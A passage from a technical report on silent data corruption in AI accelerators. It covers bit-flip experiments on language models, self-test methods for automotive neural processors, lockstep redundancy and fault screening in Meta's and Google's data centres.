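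A circuit's size was a poor guide to its importance. The most sensitive block was the traversal unit, which controls the order that data reach the multipliers. The activation unit has almost the same area but was far less sensitive, because it works on finished results and the network often masks small errors in them. Hardening the chip's flip-flops (the circuits that hold single bits between clock cycles) did not meet the limit by itself. The smaller versions met it with the traversal unit and weight decoder duplicated and most of the rest hardened. The paper gives the extra area as 38% in one place and 53% in another, compared with about 100% for duplicating everything.

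### Which bits and number formats matter

Nearly all the danger from bit flips in floating-point numbers comes from the top exponent bit. In FP16, flipping it turns 0.5 into 32,768. The five exponent bits of 0.5 are 01110. The three after the top bit are already 1, so flipping any of them makes the number smaller, which at most removes one small term from a sum of thousands and rarely matters. Flipping the last exponent bit only doubles the value. The same reasoning applies to any number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights.

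Experiments also show that flipping the top exponent bit does more harm than flipping the lowest bits. With FP16 and the small model Phi-3.5-mini, Huang and colleagues measured 62.79% accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test when they flipped the top exponent bit of an intermediate value, and over 80% when they flipped any other bit. Chai and colleagues flipped bits in 32-bit GPU registers. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, up to about 24% of flips in the top exponent bit silently changed the output, compared with under 1% of flips in the lowest bits. Flipping the sign bit, which is next to the top exponent bit, did far less harm.

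A flip in any bit position can cause a crash, because registers also hold memory addresses, and an error anywhere in an address can send the program to the wrong place. About 17% of flips in the low-order bits crashed the program or stopped it with an error, though flips there hardly ever changed an answer silently. Faults in integer instructions, which compute addresses, mostly led to crashes, while faults in floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent corruptions. An experiment that flips bits only in weights and intermediate values can't detect these crashes.

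Chai and colleagues also varied the number of flips. One flip led to a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs, averaged over six models, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or a wrong output, eight flips would do so in 86% of runs, so here too there is no sign that faults make each other worse.

Huang and colleagues found that BF16 was the most fragile format, followed by FP32 and then FP16, and that integers were the most robust. Sun and colleagues found the same order. BF16 and FP32 have wider exponents than FP16, so one bit flip can produce a far larger number. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, kept nearly all its accuracy under faults when Sun and colleagues converted its weights to 4-bit or 8-bit integers.

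FP32's lead over BF16 comes largely from the design of the experiments. Each run flips one or two bits of a number, and a random flip hits the top exponent bit once in 32 times in FP32 but once in 16 in BF16. In real memory the number of flips isn't fixed, and an FP32 weight has twice as many bits for radiation to strike. A weight has one top exponent bit in either format, so if every stored bit is equally likely to flip, a model is about as exposed in one format as in the other.

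Changing the number format can also lower accuracy when no fault occurs. Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer in Phi-3.5-mini to 8-bit integers. On a science test, accuracy under faults rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without faults fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. With a gain of 1.25 points on faulty runs and a loss of 0.81 on normal ones, the change raises average accuracy only if at least 39% of runs suffer a fault. Working accelerators have fault rates far below that. Integers are therefore worth using for speed and memory savings, with robustness to faults as an added benefit.

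### Weights, intermediate values and layers

A wrong weight usually does more harm than a wrong intermediate value. A language model processes a prompt as a table with one row per token. When a layer multiplies this table by its weights, a wrong weight corrupts one column of the result, or one number in every token's row. The next layer mixes that column into everything else. A wrong intermediate value begins in only one row. The normalisation step that follows rescales each row to a standard size, which often limits the error's effect.

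Across all their tests, Sun and colleagues measured an average performance loss of 2.28%. The largest loss, 13.09%, occurred when two bits were flipped in one weight of Qwen2.5-7B and the model was tested on school maths problems. Most bad answers looked normal but were subtly wrong. Faults in weights also produced repeated or meaningless text in as many as 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for faults in the arithmetic.

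Sun and colleagues chose these two-bit faults because error correction can repair single flips but not double ones. But the code that server memory commonly uses does detect double flips, so a protected GPU would normally report these faults. The results apply better to memory without error correction, or to weights that changed before the hardware computed their check bits, for example while the host was converting them.

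Sun and colleagues advise designers to prioritize protecting memory over protecting arithmetic. This advice follows from how much harm each fault does, but how often faults occur also matters. In ByteDance's incidents, the memory already had error correction, and the faults were in the logic.

Whether a wrong weight or a wrong intermediate value reduces accuracy more can depend on how long the fault lasts. When Huang and colleagues injected faults only while the model was producing its first answer token, a wrong intermediate value cut accuracy on the yes-or-no test from 84.00% to 79.35%, while a wrong weight cut it only to 83.11%. Programming tasks have longer answers, and the weight stays wrong throughout. On those tasks, faults injected while the model was reading the prompt cut average accuracy from 42.43% to 40.18% for intermediate values and to 38.23% for weights.

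In these experiments, the software restores each corrupted weight before the next run, so the error affects only one answer. A server doesn't restore its weights between answers, so a corrupted weight in its memory can affect every user until somebody reloads the model. The published figures therefore measure the harm per answer, and the total harm depends on how soon someone notices the error.

Language models also store intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, which can fill much of a GPU's memory. Flips there did less harm on average, lowering accuracy on the science test by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points. However, the effect varied widely between layers. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in the cache of layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in that of layer 9.

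When a fault occurs near the end of a network, few later layers remain to dampen it. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they injected faults into the last three or four layers. Chai and colleagues found that the most vulnerable part was the final step, which turns numbers into a choice of token. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18% of errors in that step changed the output, while generally under 2% of errors in normalisation steps did.

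The evidence on early layers conflicts. Huang and colleagues found them robust, while Chai and colleagues measured an error rate of nearly 30% in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Chai and colleagues made 5,000 injections, an average of fewer than 180 per layer of that model. The two studies also used different models and definitions of harm, so neither result is conclusive. Protecting only a model's last layers would be unwise without first testing that model.

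The effect of model size is also unsettled. Sun and colleagues saw no trend with size between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Chai and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to crash or give a changed output than smaller ones in the same family, but they tested only two sizes per family, all below 4 billion parameters.

### Expert routing and long answers

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several sub-networks and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A fault in an expert that the router doesn't pick has no effect. Huang and colleagues found that, with a fault in a weight, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE lost 0.66 points on the science test, while a smaller model from the same family without experts lost 1.38.

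The router is a weak point. Sun and colleagues put faults only in the routers' weights during a translation task. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token, so about 37% of router faults altered the text. Translation scores fell by about 2%. The router is also very small (under 0.1% of parameters in Phi-3.5-MoE), so random faults seldom land there and protecting it adds little overhead.

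The two studies disagree about mixtures of experts on multiple-choice questions. The model that Sun and colleagues tested did slightly worse than its counterpart without experts. They suggest that an error from a wrong weight in one expert can spread to all tokens and then change the routing in later layers. On translation and question answering, the model did better than its counterpart because later tokens often avoid the bad expert. Each study tested only one mixture-of-experts model, so the disagreement may be due to the models.

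In a longer answer, an error has more time to spread, but the model also has more time to recover. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 3.2% on tasks in which the model writes text and 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks. The drop was largest on school maths. In one example, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus in the second step of a solution, and the final answer was wrong.

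Yet faults did less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered the same maths problems directly. Arithmetic faults during the reasoning barely changed the final score, because the model often recovered from a wrong token. A wrong weight lowered the score by about 10%, which was still better than without the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues studied individual tokens by injecting 100 faults at every fourth step from step 4 to step 64 of one maths problem. With faults at most of these steps, the model still answered correctly nearly every time, but faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that these two steps produced numbers the calculation depended on, while faults at words like "the" did no harm.

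These findings may not carry over to current reasoning models, which can write many thousands of tokens before they answer. The programming test that Huang and colleagues used allowed at most 512 tokens. A long run gives the model more chances to correct an error, but it also exposes the model to hardware faults for longer, and a wrong weight stays wrong throughout the run.

### Are neural networks robust to soft errors?

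TR 5469 describes deep neural networks as having low vulnerability to soft errors. This is broadly right for a single transient bit flip in the arithmetic of an image classifier or language model, and more so if the model uses integer weights. Most flips hit bits that hardly matter, later layers dampen many of the rest, and a small change in the scores often leaves the top answer unchanged.

It fails once the fault lasts or spreads, as with the defective GPUs at ByteDance. A bit flip in a control circuit or an address can also crash the program, regardless of what the network has learned. Altering individual weights, as TR 5469 suggests, does not reproduce any of these faults.

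Even a low rate of faults that change a model's outputs can be too high for the application. The image classifiers on the Ethos-U55 missed the limit for ASIL D, although image classifiers have a reputation for tolerating faults. A claim that a model tolerates faults therefore needs a rate for the particular network, number format and chip.

Meta had to find such a number for a chip in service. Its second-generation accelerator, MTIA 2i, runs recommendation models, which rank items such as advertisements. To save cost and power, the designers chose memory without built-in error correction. The chip's memory controller could correct errors instead, but this would reduce throughput by 10–15%. Given that loss, and because a recommendation model's output is only a statistical estimate, it was reasonable to ask whether the chip could run without error correction.

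Meta found memory errors in 24% of the first 1,700 servers it examined, typically on just one accelerator card per server. Its engineers then injected errors to see which data were sensitive to them. The models look up users and items in large tables. Bit flips in the table rows, in the row numbers or at certain positions in floating-point weights could corrupt the output or turn it into NaN. Some of these flips were very likely to cause such failures.

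The engineers considered correcting errors only in the sensitive regions, but found no good compromise between speed and protection. Checking the memory in software was too slow. The product teams could spot the effects of bad results, such as a drop in advertising revenue, but so many errors would have overwhelmed them. Meta therefore turned on error correction for the whole memory and accepted the loss of speed.

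## Self-tests built into the chip

Error correction protects an accelerator's memory but doesn't check whether the multipliers and control circuits work. Engineers test those by applying known inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Such a self-test can find permanent faults and some intermittent ones, but not transient faults, which are over before the next test begins.

### Stuck-at faults and delay faults

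Coverage figures for self-tests nearly always refer to one of two fault models. In the stuck-at model, one point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1. To detect the fault, a test has to try to set that point to the opposite value and let the difference reach an output. Suppose input A of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, is stuck at 1. A test that applies A = 0 and B = 1 detects the fault because the gate outputs 1 instead of 0. With B = 0, the gate outputs 0 whether or not A is stuck, so the test misses the fault.

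In the transition fault model, a point in the circuit reaches the right value too late. A test for this needs two patterns in consecutive clock cycles, one to set the old value and one to change it. The circuit must then capture the result after exactly one cycle at normal speed. A slower test gives the signal time to settle, so a faulty chip passes.

Many real delays are shorter than a clock cycle, so they cause errors only under some conditions. At 1 GHz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to settle. Suppose a path normally takes 900 picoseconds and a weak connection raises that to 960. The chip still passes. If a drop in supply voltage or a rise in temperature then slows the circuit by 5%, the path takes 1,008 picoseconds and the result is wrong. A car's start-up test runs when the chip is cold and lightly loaded, so it can pass a chip that fails half an hour later on a hot motorway. Testing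 only hot chips isn't enough either, because some circuits are slower when cold at low supply voltages.

In *Special Session*, Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) link silent data corruption to these small delays, which appear only under particular combinations of voltage, frequency, temperature and workload. On a floating-point unit, factory-style test patterns detected 98.59% of stuck-at faults but only 94.94% of transition faults, a type of delay fault. Adding calculations on random numbers raised the figures to 99.40% and 96.09%, but 2,658 transition faults in this one small block still went undetected. A coverage figure therefore means little without its fault model, and most of the figures chip makers publish are for stuck-at faults.

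### Scan testing at the factory

A chip stores bits between clock cycles in flip-flops, most of which have no direct connection to the outside. For testing, designers add a scan mode that links the flip-flops into long chains. The factory's test machine then works as follows:

1. It switches the chip to scan mode and shifts a pattern into the chains, one bit per clock cycle.
2. It switches the chip back to normal mode for one cycle, or two for a delay test. The logic between the flip-flops computes a result, and the flip-flops capture it.
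3. It shifts the result out, while the next pattern moves in, and compares it with the expected result.

Software for automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) calculates test patterns from the circuit design. Scan testing at the factory doesn't interrupt any work because the chip is not yet in use.

Scan testing leaves gaps. Angione and colleagues calculate that 99% coverage of a chip with a billion gates leaves about 10 million possible faults untested, and a bad chip passes only if its defect is one of them. Raising the coverage takes many more patterns, but the test machine's memory and the time available per chip are limited. A chip also has too many signal paths to test each one for small delays. Scan patterns can put a circuit into states that never occur in normal use, and they may not test how its blocks work together at full speed.

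### Logic self-test

Logic built-in self-test (logic BIST) lets a chip run scan tests without factory test equipment. A small circuit generates the test patterns, the scan chains apply them, and another circuit compresses the responses into a short number called a signature. The chip compares this signature with a stored correct one.

In a 4-bit register, for example, every bit moves one place to the right in each cycle, and the new left-hand bit is 1 if the two right-hand bits were different and 0 if they were the same. Starting from 1000, the register produces 0100, 0010, 1001, 1100 and so on, going through all 15 non-zero patterns before it repeats.

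A similar register compresses the responses. It starts at 0000 and flips the new left-hand bit whenever the next response bit is 1. The correct response, 10110100, leaves the signature 1101 in the register. If a fault changes the third bit, making the response 10010100, the register ends at 1011 and the test fails. The probability that a random error produces the correct signature by chance is one in 16 with a 4-bit signature and one in 4.3 billion with a 32-bit signature.

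The generated patterns are a bigger limitation, because they can miss faults that very few inputs reveal. Consider a circuit that outputs 1 only when a 32-bit number is zero. If its output is stuck at 0, only one pattern in 4.3 billion reveals the fault, and a test of a few milliseconds will almost certainly miss it.

Logic BIST takes over the circuits it tests, so it usually runs when a vehicle starts or stops. Infineon describes a microcontroller whose start-up test takes 5–6 milliseconds and covers 90% of stuck-at faults in the safety logic, such as the error-correction circuits and the comparators that check duplicated processors. That logic contains only about 8–10% of the flip-flops. The shut-down test covers 90% of stuck-at faults in all the digital logic and takes 50 milliseconds for each section of the chip. While either test runs, the whole device is in scan mode and can't do anything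 else.

Testing the safety logic first is sensible. A broken comparator is a latent fault, and testing at every start means it can stay hidden for at most one journey.

On NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX vehicle platform, the test covers the whole main chip. According to NVIDIA's *IST*, a separate safety microcontroller requests the test with an electrical signal when the driver switches the car on. A test controller then takes over the main chip, loads test patterns from flash storage, runs logic and memory tests, and writes the results back to storage. After the chip restarts normally, a program checks the results and sends them to the microcontroller. The car maker's software determines the response. NVIDIA's stated aim is coverage above 90%, for certification at ASIL B.

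NVIDIA's *Key-IST Usage Requirements* warns that after a normal start the program returns the results of the last test, even if no test has just run, so a car maker can mistake an old result for a new one. The microcontroller should accept a pass only if it requested a test and received the signal that the test had finished. Results are also invalid after a software installation until the test runs again.

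If the test patterns are stored outside the chip, a supplier could add a test for a defect that it discovers later. Conventional built-in tests cannot be changed once the chip is in use, according to a patent, *In system test of chips in functional systems*. For data-centre GPUs, Angione and colleagues point instead to NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, a software tool that operators can run across many machines.

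### Memory self-test

Memory has a regular structure, so a short routine can test it thoroughly. Most memory tests are march tests, which step through the addresses in order. A common one, March C−, has six steps:

1. Write 0 to every address.
2. Going up through the addresses, check that each holds 0, then write 1.
3. Going up again, check for 1, then write 0.
4. Going down, check for 0, then write 1.
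5. Going down again, check for 1, then write 0.
6. Check that every address holds 0.

The test goes through the cells in both directions because writing to one cell can disturb another. If writing 1 to cell 5 also sets cell 4 to 1, the upward pass misses the fault because cell 4 already holds 1 when the test reaches cell 5. The downward pass writes to cell 5 first, then reads 1 from cell 4, which should still hold 0.

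The March C− memory test performs ten operations per address, so it takes 10 milliseconds to test a million addresses at one operation per nanosecond. Testing 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory with a bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second takes at least 0.27 seconds.

Many memories include spare rows or columns. The self-test records the failing addresses, a repair circuit redirects them to spares, and the test runs again to confirm the repair. Synopsys' *Addressing Functional Safety in SoCs with Automotive Test Solutions* describes a commercial system that combines testing and repair in this way.

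A march test erases the memory's contents. *PBIST*, part of the documentation for a family of vehicle processors called Jacinto, therefore requires a different processor core to run the test and reset the tested part afterwards. The test is meant to run at start-up or once per journey. Electronic Design describes a less disruptive test that runs in short bursts during normal operation. The controller reads a few memory locations, tests them, and writes the original contents back. It can also correct single flipped bits before a second flip in the same word makes them uncorrectable.

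Neither kind tests the arithmetic. A quick march test can also miss a cell that loses its value after a delay, because the test rereads each cell too soon.

### Software tests with known answers

A software test library is a set of programs that run fixed calculations on the normal hardware and compare the answers with stored ones. It needs no scan chains and can run at start-up, in idle time or between camera frames. The circuits being tested can't do other work during a test.

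In *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, Likhopoy, Park and colleagues describe a self-test for a Samsung neural processor. The processor's control core starts a watchdog timer and sends a known task to the calculation blocks, which read the inputs, process them and write the outputs. The core then compares a checksum of the outputs with the correct one and raises an alarm if they differ. If a fault makes the processor hang, the watchdog timer runs out and triggers a separate alarm.

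The team measured coverage by injecting stuck-at faults into an emulated copy of the design. For one block, the first test was a task from real application software, which detected only 38.29% of the faults. That task used only part of the arithmetic and almost none of the control logic, so running a normal application without visible errors is a weak test of a processor. Seven rounds of improvement raised coverage for that block to 81.96%. In the largest blocks, four rounds raised coverage from 36.70% to 90.26%.

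Some of the improvements came from choosing better test inputs. Results near the top or bottom of the range often hit a limit, where the hardware replaces every value beyond the limit with the limit itself and hides the error. The team chose inputs whose results fell in the middle of the range, and switched off steps that could also hide errors.

The final coverage was 91.49%, just above the 91.21% that the team needed to meet ASIL B with a margin for sampling error. About a fifth of the failure rate behind this figure comes from faults that the engineers classed as harmless and counted as covered. Without those faults, coverage is about 89%. Coverage was weakest in the control block, where the test detected only 241 of roughly 1,900 possibly harmful faults, or 13%. This barely affects the total, because the control block accounts for only 2% of the failure rate, but a control fault can corrupt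 a large part of the output. The team injected only stuck-at faults, so the results don't show how well the test detects delay faults.

### Turning factory patterns into small networks

Writing such tests by hand is slow. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, Yi He's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, automates most of the work, with one method for the circuits that calculate and another for those that move data. The thesis tries this approach on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design.

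The calculation circuits have a simple structure, so ATPG software can generate good test patterns for them. Applying the patterns without scan chains is difficult because the accelerator can only run neural networks, so the method turns each pattern into a tiny network. NVDLA has 16 units that each multiply 64 inputs by 64 weights and add the products. A network with 64 inputs and 16 identical sets of weights delivers the same pattern to all 16 units at once. The stuck-at test for these units consists of 5,802 such networks.

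Delay tests need two different patterns in consecutive cycles, but NVDLA changes the weights only once every 16 cycles. Each test network for the multiplying units therefore runs for 17 cycles and applies the two patterns in the last two cycles.

Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) works poorly on control circuits because their behaviour depends on a long history of earlier steps. A car's accelerator usually runs only one or a few networks, so the test for these circuits only needs to detect faults that would affect those networks. It can do this by running the networks' own layers with specially chosen numbers.

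Suppose a layer should use the weights 3 and 1, but a control fault makes it fetch 1 and 2. With inputs 1 and 2, the correct sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the faulty sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so the test misses the fault. Inputs 2 and 4 don't help, because they only double both sums. Inputs 3 and 1 expose the fault, because the correct sum is 10 and the faulty sum is 5. In general, a layer with n weights per output needs n sets of inputs that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The outputs then form n equations with only one solution, so if all the outputs are right, the weights must be right too. Random inputs met this condition in all 100 trials.

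| Circuits in NVDLA | Stuck-at coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation circuits, all faults | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Calculation circuits, faults that a running program can detect | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Control circuits, faults that affect the installed network | 100% | 100% |

Random test programs covered less than 80% of the design. The 100% figure comes from a mathematical proof and depends on its assumptions. The proof assumes that a fault affects the control of weights or of inputs, but not both, and that the wrong weights are the same in every calculation. If an intermittent fault fetched wrong weights for only one output, the sum could still be right by coincidence, as in the example with inputs 1 and 2. The control test also has to change if the car maker installs a new network with different layers.

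The complete delay test takes from 1.57 milliseconds for the network EfficientNet B2 to 17.28 milliseconds for DenseNet, assuming a 2.5 GHz clock. Testing the calculation circuits takes only 0.44 milliseconds of this.

Yi He argues that the tests are short enough to run during normal operation. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues object in *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs* (2023) that loading thousands of test networks takes significant time and that the test can run only at start-up or reset. Yi He's thesis says the tests need up to 650 megabytes of storage. Reading that much from flash at 400 megabytes per second would take 1.6 seconds, so the objection is right for a system that loads the tests each time. A car maker could avoid the repeated loading by keeping the tests in main memory, if the car's computer has enough to spare.

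### Test images

Ruospo and colleagues test the hardware without changing the installed network. They calculate which pixel values, when multiplied by the network's existing first-layer weights, would reveal faults in the multipliers. They arrange these values into images, run them between ordinary images, and compare the first layer's output with the correct output.

For a small image classifier, six test images detected 94.74% of stuck-at faults in the multipliers of a 128-core GPU. The test took 0.35 milliseconds and needed 467 kilobytes. Six ordinary photographs detected about 85%. These figures are for an open-source multiplier used in place of NVIDIA's own, and the images don't target the scheduler or other control circuits. The method also requires knowing which core performs which multiplication, which GPU makers don't always publish.

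Other researchers choose existing images that are hard for the network to classify. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are almost equal, even a small hardware error can change the answer. *Safety Grading in DNNs* (Murphy, 2024) describes a study in which researchers at Intel and the University of Texas at Dallas simulated faults in a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. They picked the images for which the network's highest score was lowest. For faults that made the network misclassify 5% of images, ten randomly chosen images detected 25% of the faults, while ten images picked by this method detected all of them.

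Murphy's article presents this as a way to check a self-driving car's accelerator at start-up, but the study used small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects, sorted into ten classes. Ten images may not be enough for a driving network, which has to find many objects in one large picture. The 100% coverage figure is hard to compare with the others because it includes only faults that reduce accuracy.

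Faults with smaller effects are harder to detect this way. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024), a survey of these methods, describes a set of 10 or 11 generated images that detected 90% of faults in the sign and exponent bits of 32-bit numbers but only 30% of those in the mantissa bits. This is partly because many methods check only the final label. Comparing all the output scores takes little extra work and can detect errors that leave the label unchanged.

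The two approaches can be combined. In *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) put calculated pixel values into an image, then adjusted the remaining pixels until the network gave all ten digits nearly equal scores. Checking only the label predicted for this one image detected 96.01% of stuck-at faults in a small chip's integer multiplier.

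### How often a vehicle has to test

A self-test prevents harm only if the vehicle detects the fault and reacts in time. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval. In the worst case, a fault appears just after the part of the test that would have detected it, so the requirement is

test interval + test duration + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose that a wrong result becomes dangerous after 200 milliseconds and that the car needs 50 milliseconds to switch to a backup system. A camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds and the network takes 25 milliseconds to process it, which leaves 8 milliseconds free. The longest Chicago test takes 17.28 milliseconds, so it doesn't fit into one gap, but it can be split across three gaps at about 5.8 milliseconds each. The full test then repeats every 100 milliseconds, and in the worst case the car finishes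 switching to the backup about 156 milliseconds (100 + 5.8 + 50) after a fault appears. This meets the limit but uses 17% of the accelerator's time. The six test images would use about 0.35% at the same interval, but they test only the multipliers.

Infineon's shut-down test could not run between frames. It stops the chip for 50 milliseconds per section, which is longer than a frame.

The table assumes that permanent faults occur at a rate of 1,000 FIT while the car is driving, and that the last part of each test takes 5.8 milliseconds.

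| Test interval | Coverage | Longest time from fault to safe state | Faults not handled in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up only | 99% | The rest of the journey, and the next start-up test | 1,000 FIT |
| 100 ms | 90% | 156 ms | 100 FIT |
| 33 ms | 90% | 89 ms | 100 FIT |
| 100 ms | 99% | 156 ms | 10 FIT |

Once the interval between tests is short enough, better coverage helps with permanent faults but more frequent testing doesn't, because the test misses the same ones each time. Even a start-up test with excellent coverage can't prevent harm from a fault that appears and does damage during the same journey, although it does stop the car from setting off with that fault the next day.

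### The dispute over lockstep

In lockstep, two copies of a circuit perform the same calculation, and a comparator raises an alarm when their outputs differ. The copies often run a few cycles apart so that one electrical disturbance doesn't affect both in the same way. Lockstep detects transient, intermittent and permanent faults as soon as they change an output, without waiting for the next test, at whatever voltage and temperature the chip is running. It misses design errors that both copies share and wrong data that both receive, such as a corrupted weight. It also depends on the comparator, which needs its own test.

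The main objection to duplicating hardware is the extra chip area and power it needs. The GPU designer Imagination puts the extra area at 100%, and notes that the alternative of running every calculation twice on one circuit halves its performance. A second copy is practical for a small control processor, but an accelerator can fill much of a chip and use most of its power. Arteris' *Achieving ASIL Compliance in Automotive AI Systems* says that reaching ASIL D inside an accelerator would be extremely expensive, and suggests that this is why the industry has mostly aimed for lower levels there. Arteris still regards redundancy as a powerful strategy and includes duplicate accelerators among its options.

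In *Functional Safety Whitepaper*, written for Siemens, Boorom (2026) goes further and calls both lockstep and periodic software tests impractical for AI accelerators because these chips are so parallel. He proposes duplicating only selected parts, monitoring results statistically, and letting the chip continue with reduced performance after a fault. Siemens has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the emulation system he recommends for designing such schemes.

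The case against lockstep is strong where the accelerator takes up most of the chip, but the case against software tests is weaker. Siemens engineers helped Samsung bring a software test to the coverage needed for ASIL B, and the Chicago tests take milliseconds. But both were for processors much simpler than a large GPU, and the Samsung team left shortening its test for later. On a large GPU, a software test has to reach thousands of multipliers and a scheduler whose workings may be secret. *A Structured Method to Generate Self-Test Libraries for Tensor Cores* (Limas Sierra, Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem.

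Several designs try to get some of the benefit of lockstep with less overhead. Imagination pairs up threads, the parallel streams of work on a GPU, and runs test calculations on both whenever they are idle. A difference between the two results reveals a fault. The company's own estimates are 10% extra area and almost no effect on speed, and it aims for ASIL B. Because the method compares test calculations and not the real work, it can still miss a transient fault.

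*FORTALESA* (2025) describes a grid of multipliers with adjustable redundancy, which lets a designer protect a network's vulnerable layers more heavily than the rest. The grid needs about a sixth of the resources of fixed redundancy and runs up to three times faster, depending on how vulnerable the layers are. The designer has to know which layers are vulnerable, and studies of language models disagree about the early layers, so the saving depends on fault-injection tests of the particular network.

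Start-up tests are still necessary with any of these alternatives. Paul Cunningham of the design-software company Cadence, writing in Murphy's article, calls built-in self-test at every start "a good practical solution". It adds little hardware compared with a second accelerator, and scan chains reach circuits that no ordinary program can test. It can also check the comparators and error-correction circuits that must work for the rest of the journey. The car still needs frequent short tests or checks on the live calculations to catch faults that appear while driving.

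## Screening accelerators in data centres

A data-centre operator can take a suspect machine out of service, replace it and test it for weeks, which isn't possible with a car. The hard part is knowing which machines to suspect. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the factory tests missed, while the industry aims for at most 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption. The problem affects every type of chip, including accelerators.

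### Tests before and after deployment

Testing each chip for more than several minutes at the factory is usually impractical. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the later tests at Meta. The company that assembles the racks tests them for a few days to a week. Meta then connects the racks to its network and, before any real work starts, runs a burn-in, a set of test programs that lasts from a few hours to a couple of days.

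Operators used to stop there and rely on the hardware to report later faults. Silent faults produce no report, and some appear only as the hardware ages. In one experiment at Meta, a device did the same calculation correctly every day for six months and then began to give wrong results.

Google's records for one widely used server platform show how much a burn-in misses:

| How Google found the defective machine | Share of defective machines | Per million machines |
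|---|---|---|
| A few days of tests before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Tests after deployment, in idle time or with the machine out of service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Analysis of crashes, logs and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks inside users' software | 10% | 393 |

Each row counts only the machines that the methods above it missed, so the table doesn't rank the methods. It does show that an operator who stopped after burn-in would have left 88% of the known defective machines in service. Similarly, only a quarter of ByteDance's confirmed GPU cases showed up before deployment.

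### What GPU diagnostics check

Chip makers supply diagnostic programs for acceptance tests and later checks. AMD's *System Validation* describes one such suite for its MI300X accelerators. Some modules in the suite list the GPUs and their properties, so the operator can see whether every card is present and correctly connected. Others run benchmarks, stress tests and qualification tests. Most of the tests have no strict pass or fail condition, but AMD expects the output to fall within a reasonable range.

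Tests of speed or bandwidth can accept a range of results because healthy cards differ slightly. Such tests do not detect silent corruption, since a GPU can multiply at full speed and still get one product in a billion wrong. Before relying on a diagnostic suite, an operator should check which of its tests compare results with correct answers and which only measure performance.

Even a test that checks answers can miss a defect that appears only with certain data. Zheng and colleagues found that GPUs that pass general stress tests often fail on particular training data. Repeating the manufacturer's tests also adds little if the chip passed them at the factory. Mitra and colleagues report cases in which vendors and operators used tests that were too similar.

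Some data centres run the complete set of factory scan patterns on installed machines. Steve Pateras of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that operators can repeat this daily, weekly or monthly.

Companies also share some of what they learn. In 2023, Meta worked with Google, Microsoft and four chip designers to define test architectures and metrics. Experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies have since written a white paper on silent corruption in AI for the Open Compute Project, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*.

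### Fleetscanner, Ripple and Hardware Sentinel

Meta screens its machines in three ways. One of them, Fleetscanner, tests machines during maintenance. When a machine needs a firmware or operating-system upgrade, a repair or a new configuration, Meta first moves its work elsewhere. Fleetscanner then runs calculations with known answers before the machine goes back to work. By 2022 it had run about 68 million tests in 4 billion seconds, or roughly a minute per test. At that time, Meta tested each machine once every 180 days on average, but by 2025 it was covering the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

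Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work, rather than only during maintenance, and covers the fleet in days. In 2022 it ran about 2.5 billion tests a month in 100 million seconds of test time, an average of 40 milliseconds each. The tests can slow the live work, so Meta's engineers measured the effect on each type of workload and adjusted the amount of testing accordingly.

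Hardware Sentinel looks for defective processor cores without running tests. It analyses application exceptions, such as crashes, for anomalies tied to one core. A defective core can crash many different programs on one machine, whereas a software bug tends to crash the same program on many machines. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the company's test-based methods by 41% across several chip architectures, applications and data centres.

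Dixit and colleagues compared Fleetscanner and Ripple on one family of defects in ordinary processors (CPUs). Both methods could find 70% of the defective machines, but Ripple did so within 15 days, while Fleetscanner took about six months. Fleetscanner alone found another 23%, and Ripple alone found the remaining 7%. The defects that only Ripple found appeared when a core switched frequently between tests and live work, which a long continuous test doesn't reproduce.

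Meta uses all three methods on both AI and other machines, but the published comparison is about CPUs. Dixit and colleagues also warn that the split varies with the type of defect. The 41% figure is weak evidence about accelerators too, because Hardware Sentinel looks for anomalies in processor cores, and a GPU can return a wrong number without causing an exception on its host.

Training also makes short tests harder to schedule. A job can span thousands of hosts that have to work together, as Meta (2024) points out, so a pause on one GPU can hold up the rest. Suppose 20,000 GPUs each run a 100-millisecond test every ten minutes, and one training step takes ten seconds. If the GPUs run their tests at different times, about 330 of them run one during each step, and nearly every step takes 100 milliseconds longer, a loss of 1%. If all the GPUs run the test at the same time, the job loses 100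 milliseconds every ten minutes, or 0.017%.

### How long a test has to run

If a defect shows in a fraction p of test runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of catching it in n runs is

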